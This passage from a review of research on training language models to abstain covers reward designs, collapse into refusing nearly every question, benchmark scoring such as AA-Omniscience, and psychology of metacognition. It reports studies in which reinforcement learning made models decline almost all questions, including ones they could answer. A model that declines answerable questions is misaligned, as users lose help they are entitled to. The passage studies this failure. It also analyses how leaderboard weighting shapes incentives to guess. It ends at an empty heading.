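With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so it makes sense that neither model declined anything in the first row. Further down, Granite stopped answering entirely. In the last row, training had removed about as many of Qwen's correct answers as its errors. Before training, with "I don't know" among the options, Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. The researchers tested on only about 100 questions, so any of these percentages could easily be off by ten points.

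On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward had no effect on abstention. Before training, Granite had said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems, too seldom to be rewarded for it, the obstacle Goldberg had pointed out in 2023. The researchers then tried teaching it the phrase before reinforcement learning, by substituting it for a random 30% of the answers in a set of examples. Afterwards the model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, compared with 46% and 54% for the original model. The same model trained by reinforcement learning alone got 66% right and 34% wrong. Teaching the model to abstain first therefore led to 31 fewer correct answers and eight fewer wrong ones per hundred problems.

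### Collapse into declining everything

Granite's last row is the most common failure of these rewards. Part of the cause lies in the algorithm that most of the experiments use, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model samples a group of replies, and GRPO gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of eight replies to a question are wrong and four abstain. With a penalty of 1, the wrong replies get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1. With a penalty of 9, the advantages are the same, because the division removes the size of the gap. If all eight replies abstain, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

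Gao and colleagues found that, among the mixed groups with abstentions that their models sampled early in training, those with only abstentions and errors were the most common. Every such group pushes the model toward abstaining, so it can learn to always abstain before it learns to answer better. They call this the "abstention trap".

Even a small reward for abstaining can be enough to make a model decline almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), at the City University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With no reward for abstaining, the model reached 49% accuracy. With a reward of 0.05, it declined 99.9% of the questions, although under the threshold rule it should have answered whenever its chance of being correct was above 5%. Dividing by the standard deviation of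 each group's rewards probably explains much of this, because when a group has no correct reply, a lead of 0.05 counts for as much as a lead of 1.

The collapse did not occur when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model, even with a reward of 0.8 for abstaining. They got the best balance by setting the reward for each question according to how often an earlier version of the model had answered it correctly. The model then declined 19% of questions, and 66% of the answers it gave were correct, up from 56% with no reward for abstaining. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55% to 53%.

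Removing the division does not solve the whole problem. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, a paper of August 2026 from four American universities, prove that a model can collapse without it. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question at all, and let v be the internal quantity that sets it (the log-odds of a). Training moves v in proportion to

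a(1 − a) × [p − (1 − p)L − β(v − v₀)].

The first part of the bracket is the expected gain from answering. The rest comes from the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, whose value of v was v₀. Developers rely on that penalty, the KL anchor of the title, to bring back a model that has drifted. But both parts are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so a model that has nearly stopped answering gets almost no push in either direction.

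A model can stop answering questions it gets right because all questions share the parameters that determine whether it answers. If v were separate for each question, training would lead to something close to Chow's rule. With shared parameters, when answering everything would lose points on average, training on the questions the model gets wrong also makes it less likely to answer the others. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

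Che and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a mixture of easy and hard trivia. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, yet when forced to answer, it still got between 94% and 97% right. When the researchers cancelled the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

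They built their mixture to produce a loss on average. They also made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so refusals in free text might behave differently. But the medical results fit the theory. When forced to answer, Granite was right 47% of the time, below the 50% and 65% thresholds at which it collapsed. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time, above all four thresholds. The search agent is harder to explain this way, unless it almost never found the right answer at the start of training.

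Che and colleagues also worked out what GRPO does when almost every reply in a group abstains. If one reply in a group of eight answers and the rest abstain, its advantage is +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty, so the effective threshold is 50%. A developer who sets the penalty L at 9 to get 90% reliability would then be training the model to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right. TruthRL avoids this distortion only because its intended threshold is already 50%.

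Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must always answer and report its confidence, and people apply a confidence cut-off only when they use the model. RLCR already trains models this way, but it gives them little incentive to learn hard questions. Under RLCR, a model that reports its true chance p of being right receives an average reward of p², so improving from a 1% to a 2% chance gains only 0.0003 points. Che and colleagues doubled the reward for correctness, which raises that gain to about 0.01.

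With this reward, the small model's confidence exceeded the cut-off on about 80% of the questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state after the question, as Kadavath and colleagues had done for P(IK). They did not test whether the fix works for confidence the model states in words.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *CalibraRL*. They add a Brier penalty to the rewards for right and wrong answers, and reward abstention according to how many of the other sampled answers were wrong. They report a 30.8% lower calibration error on average across two models and three sets of questions, but acknowledge that the reward still provides no signal when every reply in a group abstains.

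### One model for every threshold

A fixed penalty trains a model for one level of caution. Kalai and colleagues had proposed stating a confidence threshold in the question. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to follow that threshold. For each training question, they picked a threshold t at random and used the prompt and penalty from Kalai's preprint. The model declined about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. It declined too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The researchers attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

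Wu and colleagues had more success when they asked the model to state its confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds. If the thresholds are evenly spread, this average is exactly RLCR's reward, although Damani and colleagues started from calibration and Wu and colleagues from abstention.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. On hard competition problems, they measured how much abstaining improved the ratio of right to wrong answers compared with answering everything, averaged over thresholds. The logarithmic gain was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5, which means ratios about 2.2 and 1.2 times higher if the logarithms are natural. Each model is compared only with itself, so this does not show that the small model was right more often. On SimpleQA, which the training did not cover, the small model's calibration error was similar to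 that of much larger models. As with the BlenderBot calibrator, it could have achieved this just by always reporting low confidence.

They also found that the critic's final prediction was a strong baseline for estimating confidence. The critic is a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside the model to predict the reward. Kadavath and colleagues' value head had predicted success in a similar way, but from the question alone.

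In October 2026, He, He and colleagues explained in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* why stating the threshold had failed. Wu and colleagues had used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the division erased nearly all trace of the threshold. He and colleagues dropped the division, but then a few questions with a threshold t close to 1 could dominate the training, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. They therefore multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the best decision unchanged, and raised b gradually from 0 to 1. The model never learned to tell the thresholds apart when b was fixed at 1, and its behavior fluctuated wildly when b was fixed at 0.

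The method worked on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On competition mathematics, raising the requested accuracy removed wrong answers much faster than right ones.

The results were weaker on factual questions. He and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model on a revised version of SimpleQA, averaging its score over ten thresholds t, with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Their model scored −0.132. RLCR, with a cut-off applied to its stated confidence, scored −0.311, no better than ordinary training at −0.309. All three would have scored higher by declining every question. He and colleagues' model fell short of the requested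 accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. This implies that only about 9% of the answers it chose to give were right, if that share was similar at every threshold, compared with 8.3% when it had to answer every question. Training with this reward made the model decline more factual questions but barely improved its choice of which ones to decline.

### Employers and cited motives

Wu and He both list ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, as an affiliation, although He did the work as an intern. Some of the researchers behind the search agent work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. They published the agent's weights, so one released research model has documented training of this kind. None of the papers describes a commercial assistant trained with its reward, but papers about experimental methods seldom would, so a company may still have used one.

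These papers most clearly cite the work of Kalai and colleagues as their motive. Wu and colleagues took their framework and prompt from the preprint, He and colleagues took the idea of explicit confidence targets from it, and Che and colleagues wrote in response to the spread of its advice. The experiments at ByteDance have the strongest grade of evidence, a stated reason, but that reason connects the training to the argument about grading rather than to the studies of what models know.

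A paper by He and colleagues cites the study by Kadavath and colleagues, along with two other papers, for the general point that a reliable model should know when not to answer. In the *CalibraRL* paper, Zhang and colleagues cite the Kadavath study as evidence that models can assess themselves. Neither paper presents it as the source of a reward.

Other rewards had different origins. Jha and colleagues credit the three-way reward to 2019 work by Godin and colleagues, three years before the study by Kadavath and colleagues, and took their relabelled examples from R-Tuning. Shi and colleagues based their reward on *Alignment for Honesty* and do not cite Kadavath and colleagues. If the self-knowledge studies influenced these two experiments, they did so through the supervised methods that came in between.

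## Scoring rules and developer practice from late 2025 to late 2026

Kalai and colleagues had warned that another hallucination test would change little while the main leaderboards rewarded guessing. In November 2025, ten weeks after their preprint, Artificial Analysis, a company with a well-known leaderboard, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that takes points off for wrong answers. The company tests language models independently of their developers and combines the results into one score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It later added AA-Omniscience to that index.

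### How AA-Omniscience scores a guess

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from sources such as official documentation, and dropped or rewrote ambiguous ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The researchers tried the questions on several developers' models to make sure they were hard. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models have to answer from memory, without search tools.

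The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. This falls short of an open rubric because it ranks the outcomes without stating the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that assumed a penalty of nine points would decline far more questions than one that assumed half a point, and both would be following the instructions.

Another language model then grades the replies. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. On AA-Omniscience, a guess that follows an admission of ignorance counts as not attempted, so it neither gains nor loses points, whether or not it includes the right name. SimpleQA would have graded the guess on the name.

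With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and N questions in total, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i)/N,

hallucination rate = i/(N − c).

The first measure is the Omniscience Index in the paper, and Artificial Analysis now calls it the net score. It is the familiar rule with L = 1, so answering raises a model's expected score when its chance of being right is above 50%. Partially correct answers count as zero. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model got wrong, answered in part or declined.

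The table shows four models from the first round of tests. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, are approximate because Artificial Analysis rounded its percentages.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
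| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of the 36 models, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. Only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point per error, which would lower the threshold for answering from 50% to 33%.

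They also found that larger models knew more but did not consistently hallucinate less, which suggests that developers can influence knowledge and hallucination separately. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that launched the test, reported one of the lower hallucination rates, 51%, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was by then more than a year old. Meta had trained that model's family with its knowledge probe, so one would expect this result if the probe worked, though the smaller Llama 3.1 8B had guessed freely in the tests by Gao and colleagues.

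Jackson and colleagues give the company's reasons for the penalty. They cite *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for the claim that benchmarks reward guessing, and they credit the formula to the SimpleQA paper, which had suggested a fixed penalty. A stated reason is the strongest grade of evidence for why grading changed, but these reasons come from OpenAI's work on scoring rules. Adam Kalai co-wrote the first paper and contributed to the second by pointing out a flaw in SimpleQA's F-score. Jackson and colleagues cite neither the study by Kadavath and colleagues nor the other early studies of self-knowledge.

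### What an 86% hallucination rate means

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how easily people can misread the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports an accuracy of 57%, the highest it had recorded, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The second figure does not mean that 86% of the model's answers were false. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers made up

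0.86 × 43% = 37%

of all questions. It declined or partly answered the remaining 6%. The net score is 57 − 37 = 20, which matches the figure that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed in April 2026.

The Live in the Future blog post *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divided 86 by 57 to conclude that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The two percentages have different denominators, so the correct ratio is 37 false answers to 57 correct ones, or about 0.65.

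Readers can also calculate a model's accuracy from its published net score and hallucination rate. If A is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the net score divided by 100 is A − h(1 − A). Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 36% and a net score of 26 for Claude Opus 4.7, and a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score |
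|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 33 |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 100.)

Whether GPT-5.5 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.7 depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. GPT-5.5 gave about 11 more right answers per hundred questions and 17 more wrong ones, so it scores higher if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses less than about 0.7. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gave only about two more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, so the penalty would have to be below about 0.1.

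### How each developer's models changed

Google made the clearest change. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for both accuracy and net score at its release in November 2025, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) reported a hallucination rate of 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed net scores of 16 for Gemini 3 Pro and 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

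Both pairs of figures imply an accuracy of about 55%. The net score improved entirely because wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to 22%, with no visible loss of correct answers. In the experiments by Yang et al. and Cheng et al., models trained to decline always lost some correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been able to answer more questions than its predecessor but declined some of them, or it may have been very good at identifying its likely mistakes.

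OpenAI's scores improved in a different way, entirely through greater knowledge. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 39% to 57% and the net score from about −10 to 20, while the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%. Had that rate stayed at 81%, the score would have reached 22, so a slightly greater readiness to guess lowered it by two points. Part of the small rise in the rate may come from the models' different effort settings, high for GPT-5 and xhigh for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis likewise attributed most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 to knowledge, with a modest improvement in hallucination. Seven months after OpenAI's researchers had blamed accuracy grading for guessing, the company's leading model still answered nearly every question.

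By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a net score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra. To reach that score, Astra would have needed an accuracy of about 70% if its hallucination rate matched GPT-5.5's, or a hallucination rate of about 30% if its accuracy matched GPT-5.5's. The net score alone doesn't show how much accuracy and the hallucination rate each changed.

From Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose from 36% to about 46% and the hallucination rate fell from 48% to 36%. The net score rose by about 21 points, roughly two thirds from greater knowledge and one third from fewer guesses. Claude Opus 4.6, released between the two models, had a net score of 14.

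xAI's rate changed more than any other company's, except perhaps Google's. It fell from 64% for Grok 4 in November 2025 to 17% for Grok 4.20 by April 2026, the lowest on the leaderboard. A low rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful, as Claude 4.5 Haiku's results had shown.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the questions in AA-Omniscience. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and excludes those that most models could answer, as well as the 600 that the company had made public. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, but version 1.1 can be used to compare two Google models released close together. The *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, with the next lowest, 11%. Carbon has the highest net score, 54, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.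 Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it is at most 46, and its accuracy is at most about 48%.

Google made Carbon a little less cautious than Argon. Per hundred questions, Carbon gave at least ten more right answers and only two or three more wrong ones. A user would prefer Argon only if they set the penalty for an error above about four points.

The news article *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a lower figure than Artificial Analysis's own page, which lists 11%. Voss may have confused the two Gemini models, or may have reported errors as a share of all questions, which for Carbon is about 4.6%.

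Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new questions, 68%, but a net score of 46. This implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of 69%. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates in November 2025, so the company did not keep that lead with every later model. Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point.

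All these results come from a prompt that encourages models to admit ignorance, and most users don't write such prompts. Instructions strongly affected how often GPT-5 mini declined SimpleQA questions, so a model that declines readily on AA-Omniscience may still guess in ordinary conversation.

### The incentive in the Intelligence Index

Developers have more reason to respond to a test if it affects a ranking that customers see. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience 12% of the weight in its index, with 8% for accuracy and 4% for the non-hallucination rate. By November, these shares had risen to 10% and 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

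These percentages understate the incentive, because leading models often have similar scores. In Google DeepMind's table of results for Gemini 4, five recent models score between 49 and 59 on the index, and the top three are within two points of each other. A developer that lowered its model's hallucination rate by 50 percentage points, without losing correct answers, would gain 2.5 points on the index.

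However, the index does not use the net score. It adds accuracy and non-hallucination as separate components, and this changes when a guess pays. Suppose a model has accuracy A and hallucination rate h, and consider one more question that it would otherwise decline. If it answers and is right, its accuracy rises. But there is now one question fewer that it failed to answer correctly, so its existing errors make up a larger share of the rest and its hallucination rate rises too. Since accuracy has twice the weight, answering raises the index only if the chance of being right, p, satisfies

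p > 1/(2(1 − A) + 1 − h).

To illustrate, the next table applies November's weights to the earlier results. It shows how many of the 15 available points each model would earn and how confident it would have to be for one more answer to raise its score.

| Model | Points out of 15 | Threshold for one more answer |
|---|---|---|
| One that declines everything | 5.0 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 4.9 | 71% |
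| GPT-5.5 | 6.4 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.0 | 72% |

If GPT-5.5 correctly answered a question it had declined, its score would barely rise, because the increase in its hallucination rate would cancel out the gain in accuracy. Replacing one of its wrong answers with "I don't know" would raise its score as much as replacing it with a correct answer. Roughly the same is true of Claude Fable 5.1 on the new questions. GPT-5 would score slightly below a model that never answered.

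The index therefore discourages guessing more strongly than the net score does, at least for these models, though not equally for every model. A developer could not train for the index with one fixed penalty, because the threshold changes with the model's accuracy and error rate. The prompt includes none of this information. If Artificial Analysis used the net score itself in the index, every model would face the same 50% threshold.

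### Whether the older benchmarks changed

The 2025 review by Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". By late 2026, Artificial Analysis had stopped counting or replaced several of these tests, but the replacements were mostly graded the same way.

MMLU-Pro was removed from the index first, in the revision that added AA-Omniscience. GPQA still had 6% of the weight in June 2026 but was gone by September. Both are multiple-choice tests on which leading models were already scoring near the maximum, which is reason enough to drop them. Removing them reduces the share of the index that rewards blind guessing, but both tests still give no credit for abstaining.

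HLE-Diamond, the successor to Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, chosen from the original and revised. Under the official prompt, the model gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, but Artificial Analysis grades only whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer gets the same score whether the model reports 20% or 99% confidence, and declining to answer scores no better. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the index, twice the weight of the non-hallucination rate.

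For software, the index uses FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead of SWE-bench. On both tests, an attempt that fails a required check scores zero, the same as no attempt. OpenAI likewise presented GPT-5.5 with its accuracy on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench and on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test related to SWE-bench. Neither the index nor OpenAI's reporting follows the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state the penalty for a faulty patch in the prompt.

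In its launch post, Artificial Analysis argued for treating code differently. It wrote that a model should never make up facts, whereas an attempt that might fail can be useful when someone is coding a new feature. A programmer can run the tests and throw away a bad patch, so a failed attempt may do little harm. The argument is weaker, and a score of zero for a faulty patch is too generous, when the tests miss the fault or a person has to spend an hour finding it.

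Two newer tests penalize errors within a task. Harvey LAB-AA, which is not part of the index, has models write legal documents and gives no credit for a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5% of the index, has models do office work across several simulated applications and gives no credit if the model breaks something it was supposed to leave alone.

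Such a rule gives a model reason to leave out a doubtful citation or skip a risky step, because either could forfeit points it has already earned. It gives no reason to decline the whole task, because a blank page scores zero, just as a document with an invented case does. The model learns nothing about when to admit defeat, in the terms used to describe GPT-5's training on impossible tasks. AA-Briefcase, the index's largest test of office work, lets a model abandon a task it considers impossible, but the published scoring rules list no credit for doing so.

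AA-Omniscience remains the only one of the nine tests in the index that gives "I don't know" a higher score than a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis added the test to the main ranking, as Kalai and colleagues had wanted, but left the other tests' grading largely unchanged.

### What developers' own documents add

OpenAI and Google both advertise the combined index. OpenAI's page for GPT-5.5 lists AA-Omniscience among the index's ten components, and Google's table for Gemini 4 includes the index as a measure of general capability. Both companies knew that a score they publicized took some account of false answers, but this doesn't show that either changed its training in response. Google sharply reduced guessing within months after the new test appeared, but that sequence is the weakest grade of evidence that the test influenced Google.

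In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published results from FACTS, its own suite of factuality tests, which has separate parts for answers from memory, search, images and supplied texts. Gemini 3 Pro came first, with 68.8%. On questions answered from memory, its error rate was 35% lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis had measured Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate at 88%. The two results are compatible, since a model that learns more facts makes fewer mistakes overall even if it still guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A falling error rate is therefore poor evidence that a developer has started to reward abstention.

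OpenAI's Model Spec comes closer to setting a target. It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI included this ranking in the first edition, in May 2024, so it cannot have been a response to the argument of September 2025. It resembles the rewards that Schulman and Goldberg had discussed in 2023. The ranking does not specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so it is compatible with a model that answers at 5% confidence and with one that answers only at 95%. GPT-5.5's behavior on AA-Omniscience conflicts with the ranking only if OpenAI intended a substantial penalty for errors.

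The resemblance is evidence of the third grade, a shared method, and it points to Schulman's lecture. The lecture assumed that models can tell what they know, but the Model Spec's ranking, which people also use for exam answers, would make sense even for a model that can't.

Anthropic goes further and explicitly asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It does so in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, was also first author of the 2021 paper that treated calibration as part of honesty, and she co-wrote the study by Kadavath and colleagues.

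This meets the second grade of evidence, because the same person worked on the research and on a document that guides the training. It is the most direct link between the self-knowledge studies and a developer's stated target. But Askell and colleagues had set out the aim about seven months before the study appeared. A general instruction to be calibrated also doesn't show whether Anthropic rewards abstention, labels questions by sampled answers or scores stated confidence. The results of Anthropic's models don't settle this either. Claude Opus 4.7 declined or only partly answered about a third of the questions on AA-Omniscience, while Claude Fable 5.1, on the later set, did so for about a tenth.

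## Whether the psychology of metacognition was a source

By the time Anthropic asked Claude to be calibrated, psychologists had spent about sixty years studying how well people judge their own knowledge. In the 1990s, two of them paid people to give or withhold answers under rules much like the abstention rewards of 2025. Model developers could have taken the idea from this work or developed similar rules independently.

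### Feelings of knowing

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested the common feeling of knowing an answer that won't come to mind. His participants tried to recall the answers to a set of questions. When they failed, they judged whether they would recognize the answer, and then took a multiple-choice test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, these judgments predicted fairly accurately which answers each person would recognize. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) call this the first empirical research on the feeling of knowing, and Koriat (1995) says that many later studies replicated the result.

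Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) is a similar measure, since it also predicts success without reference to a proposed answer. The psychologists also faced a similar problem of interpretation. In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) argued that people judge whether they know something by how much comes to mind while they search, rather than by inspecting their memory directly. Some of what comes to mind is wrong. A feeling of knowing can therefore be useful without directly measuring what is stored, just as P(IK) can be useful while mostly tracking how hard a question is.

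In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens gave the field its standard framework, which separates monitoring from control. Monitoring is judging one's own knowledge, and control is acting on that judgment, for example by searching longer or giving up. In these terms, stated confidence and P(IK) are monitoring, while abstention is control. The reasoning models that expressed doubt in their working and then answered anyway had a problem with control.

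Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed the research on calibration in 1982. They reported that people tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions, and can be underconfident on easy ones. The overconfidence that OpenAI measured on SimpleQA, a deliberately hard test, fits this pattern. The review also made it standard to plot the proportion of correct answers against stated confidence, with perfect calibration on the diagonal. OpenAI's two GPT-4 plots have the same form, but weather forecasters and statisticians used such plots too, so the form doesn't show whether OpenAI took it from psychology.

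### Paying people to withhold answers

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, modelled how a witness decides whether to answer or say "I don't remember". The witness retrieves a best candidate answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and gives it only if that probability reaches a threshold, which depends on the payoffs for right and wrong answers.

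They measured two results that people often confuse, quantity and accuracy. Quantity is the share of all questions that are answered correctly, and accuracy is the share of the given answers that are correct. The two are equal if people must answer every question. If people can withhold answers, raising the confidence they require before answering usually increases accuracy and lowers quantity.

Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1. In a continuous version of their simulation, a threshold of c gives

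accuracy = (1 + c)/2,

quantity = (1 − c²)/2.

Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.5 raises accuracy from 50% to 75% and lowers quantity from 50% to 37.5%. Moving it to 0.9 raises accuracy to 95% but lowers quantity to 9.5%. As the threshold rises, avoiding each further error means losing more correct answers, as Chow had also found.

Their first experiment tested 71 students at the University of Haifa on 60 general-knowledge questions. Some students recalled the answers and others chose from five options. All of them first answered every question and stated their confidence, then retook the test with permission to skip questions. On the retake, each right answer earned one shekel, and each wrong answer cost one shekel in one group and ten in the other. The table gives percentages, with the average threshold estimated from each group's choices.

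| Test and payoff | Quantity | Accuracy | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all questions answered | 46.7 | 46.7 | none |
| Recall, L = 1 | 38.0 | 76.4 | 50 |
| Recall, L = 10 | 38.5 | 88.1 | 80 |
| Five options, all questions answered | 63.5 | 63.5 | none |
| Five options, L = 1 | 47.3 | 84.4 | 71 |
| Five options, L = 10 | 43.6 | 91.1 | 88 |

After adjusting for differences in how much the students already knew, Koriat and Goldsmith found that, across both kinds of test, the larger penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. The recall rows don't show this drop in quantity because the students who faced the larger penalty happened to know more to begin with.

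A simple confidence threshold accounted for 92% of the students' decisions to answer or skip. By the rule t = L/(1 + L), the best threshold was 50% for the smaller penalty and 91% for the larger, and the students' averages were about 61% and 84%. Koriat and Goldsmith's method gives the highest threshold consistent with each person's choices, so the students facing the smaller penalty may not have been too cautious. Those facing the larger one were not cautious enough. In the recall group, students answered roughly 5% of all questions wrongly, and at ten shekels each, these errors would have outweighed the winnings. The students had been promised they would never have to pay for losses, which may have made them bolder.

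In the second experiment, the option to skip questions helped much less when monitoring failed. Thirty students answered a mixture of ordinary questions and "deceptive" ones, which tend to make people confident in a wrong answer. One deceptive question asked who composed the "Unfinished Symphony" (Schubert, though many people say Mozart or Beethoven). Students lost as much for a wrong answer as they earned for a right one. On the ordinary questions, being allowed to skip raised accuracy from 28% to 75%, while quantity fell from 28% to 22%. On the deceptive ones, accuracy rose only from 12% to 21%, and quantity fell from 12% to 8%.

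The students used similar thresholds for both kinds of question, so the difference lay in their confidence, which hardly separated right answers from wrong ones on the deceptive questions. Difficulty did not explain the difference, because accuracy rose from 11% to 63% on non-deceptive questions that were just as hard. An incentive to abstain helps only to the extent that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and this also limited He and colleagues' model on factual questions.

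### The same rule from other sources

Koriat and Goldsmith used error penalties of 1 and 10, and TruthRL's reward also uses a penalty of 1. But the language-model papers that name a source for their penalty name decision theory, exams or earlier machine learning rather than the psychology of metacognition.

The resemblance most likely comes from a common source. Koriat and Goldsmith extended signal detection theory, which grew out of the statistical decision theory that Chow also used. Anyone who starts from that mathematics and penalizes errors will arrive at a threshold. The shared structure is therefore poor evidence that the psychology influenced the rewards, even though the psychology came first.

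Tian and colleagues drew on psychology for their four-guess prompt, but they used it to question models that were already trained. No developer is known to have used the idea in training.

Researchers have since given models tests that closely resemble the Haifa experiments. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes giving 11 frontier models prompts that list the points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", with penalties as high as 100 points. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses penalties of 1, 3 and 4 and wording from Kalai and colleagues.

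*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) comes closest to the original design. The models first answer four-option questions without being allowed to abstain, which gives a measure of their confidence. They then see the same questions with an option to abstain. In a third phase the researchers alter the models' internal activity during the task, and in a fourth they tell the models what threshold to use. The researchers conclude that a model's confidence causes it to answer or abstain, depending on how that confidence compares with a threshold, as in Koriat and Goldsmith's model of people. The paper studies how models behave, and no developer is known to have changed its training because of it.

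Some proposals for reducing hallucination also use the language of metacognition. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites a psychological review of the relation between monitoring and control. The paper appeared after developers had begun to report abstention and after Kalai and colleagues had argued for penalties, so it cannot have prompted either.

### What users infer from a model's answer

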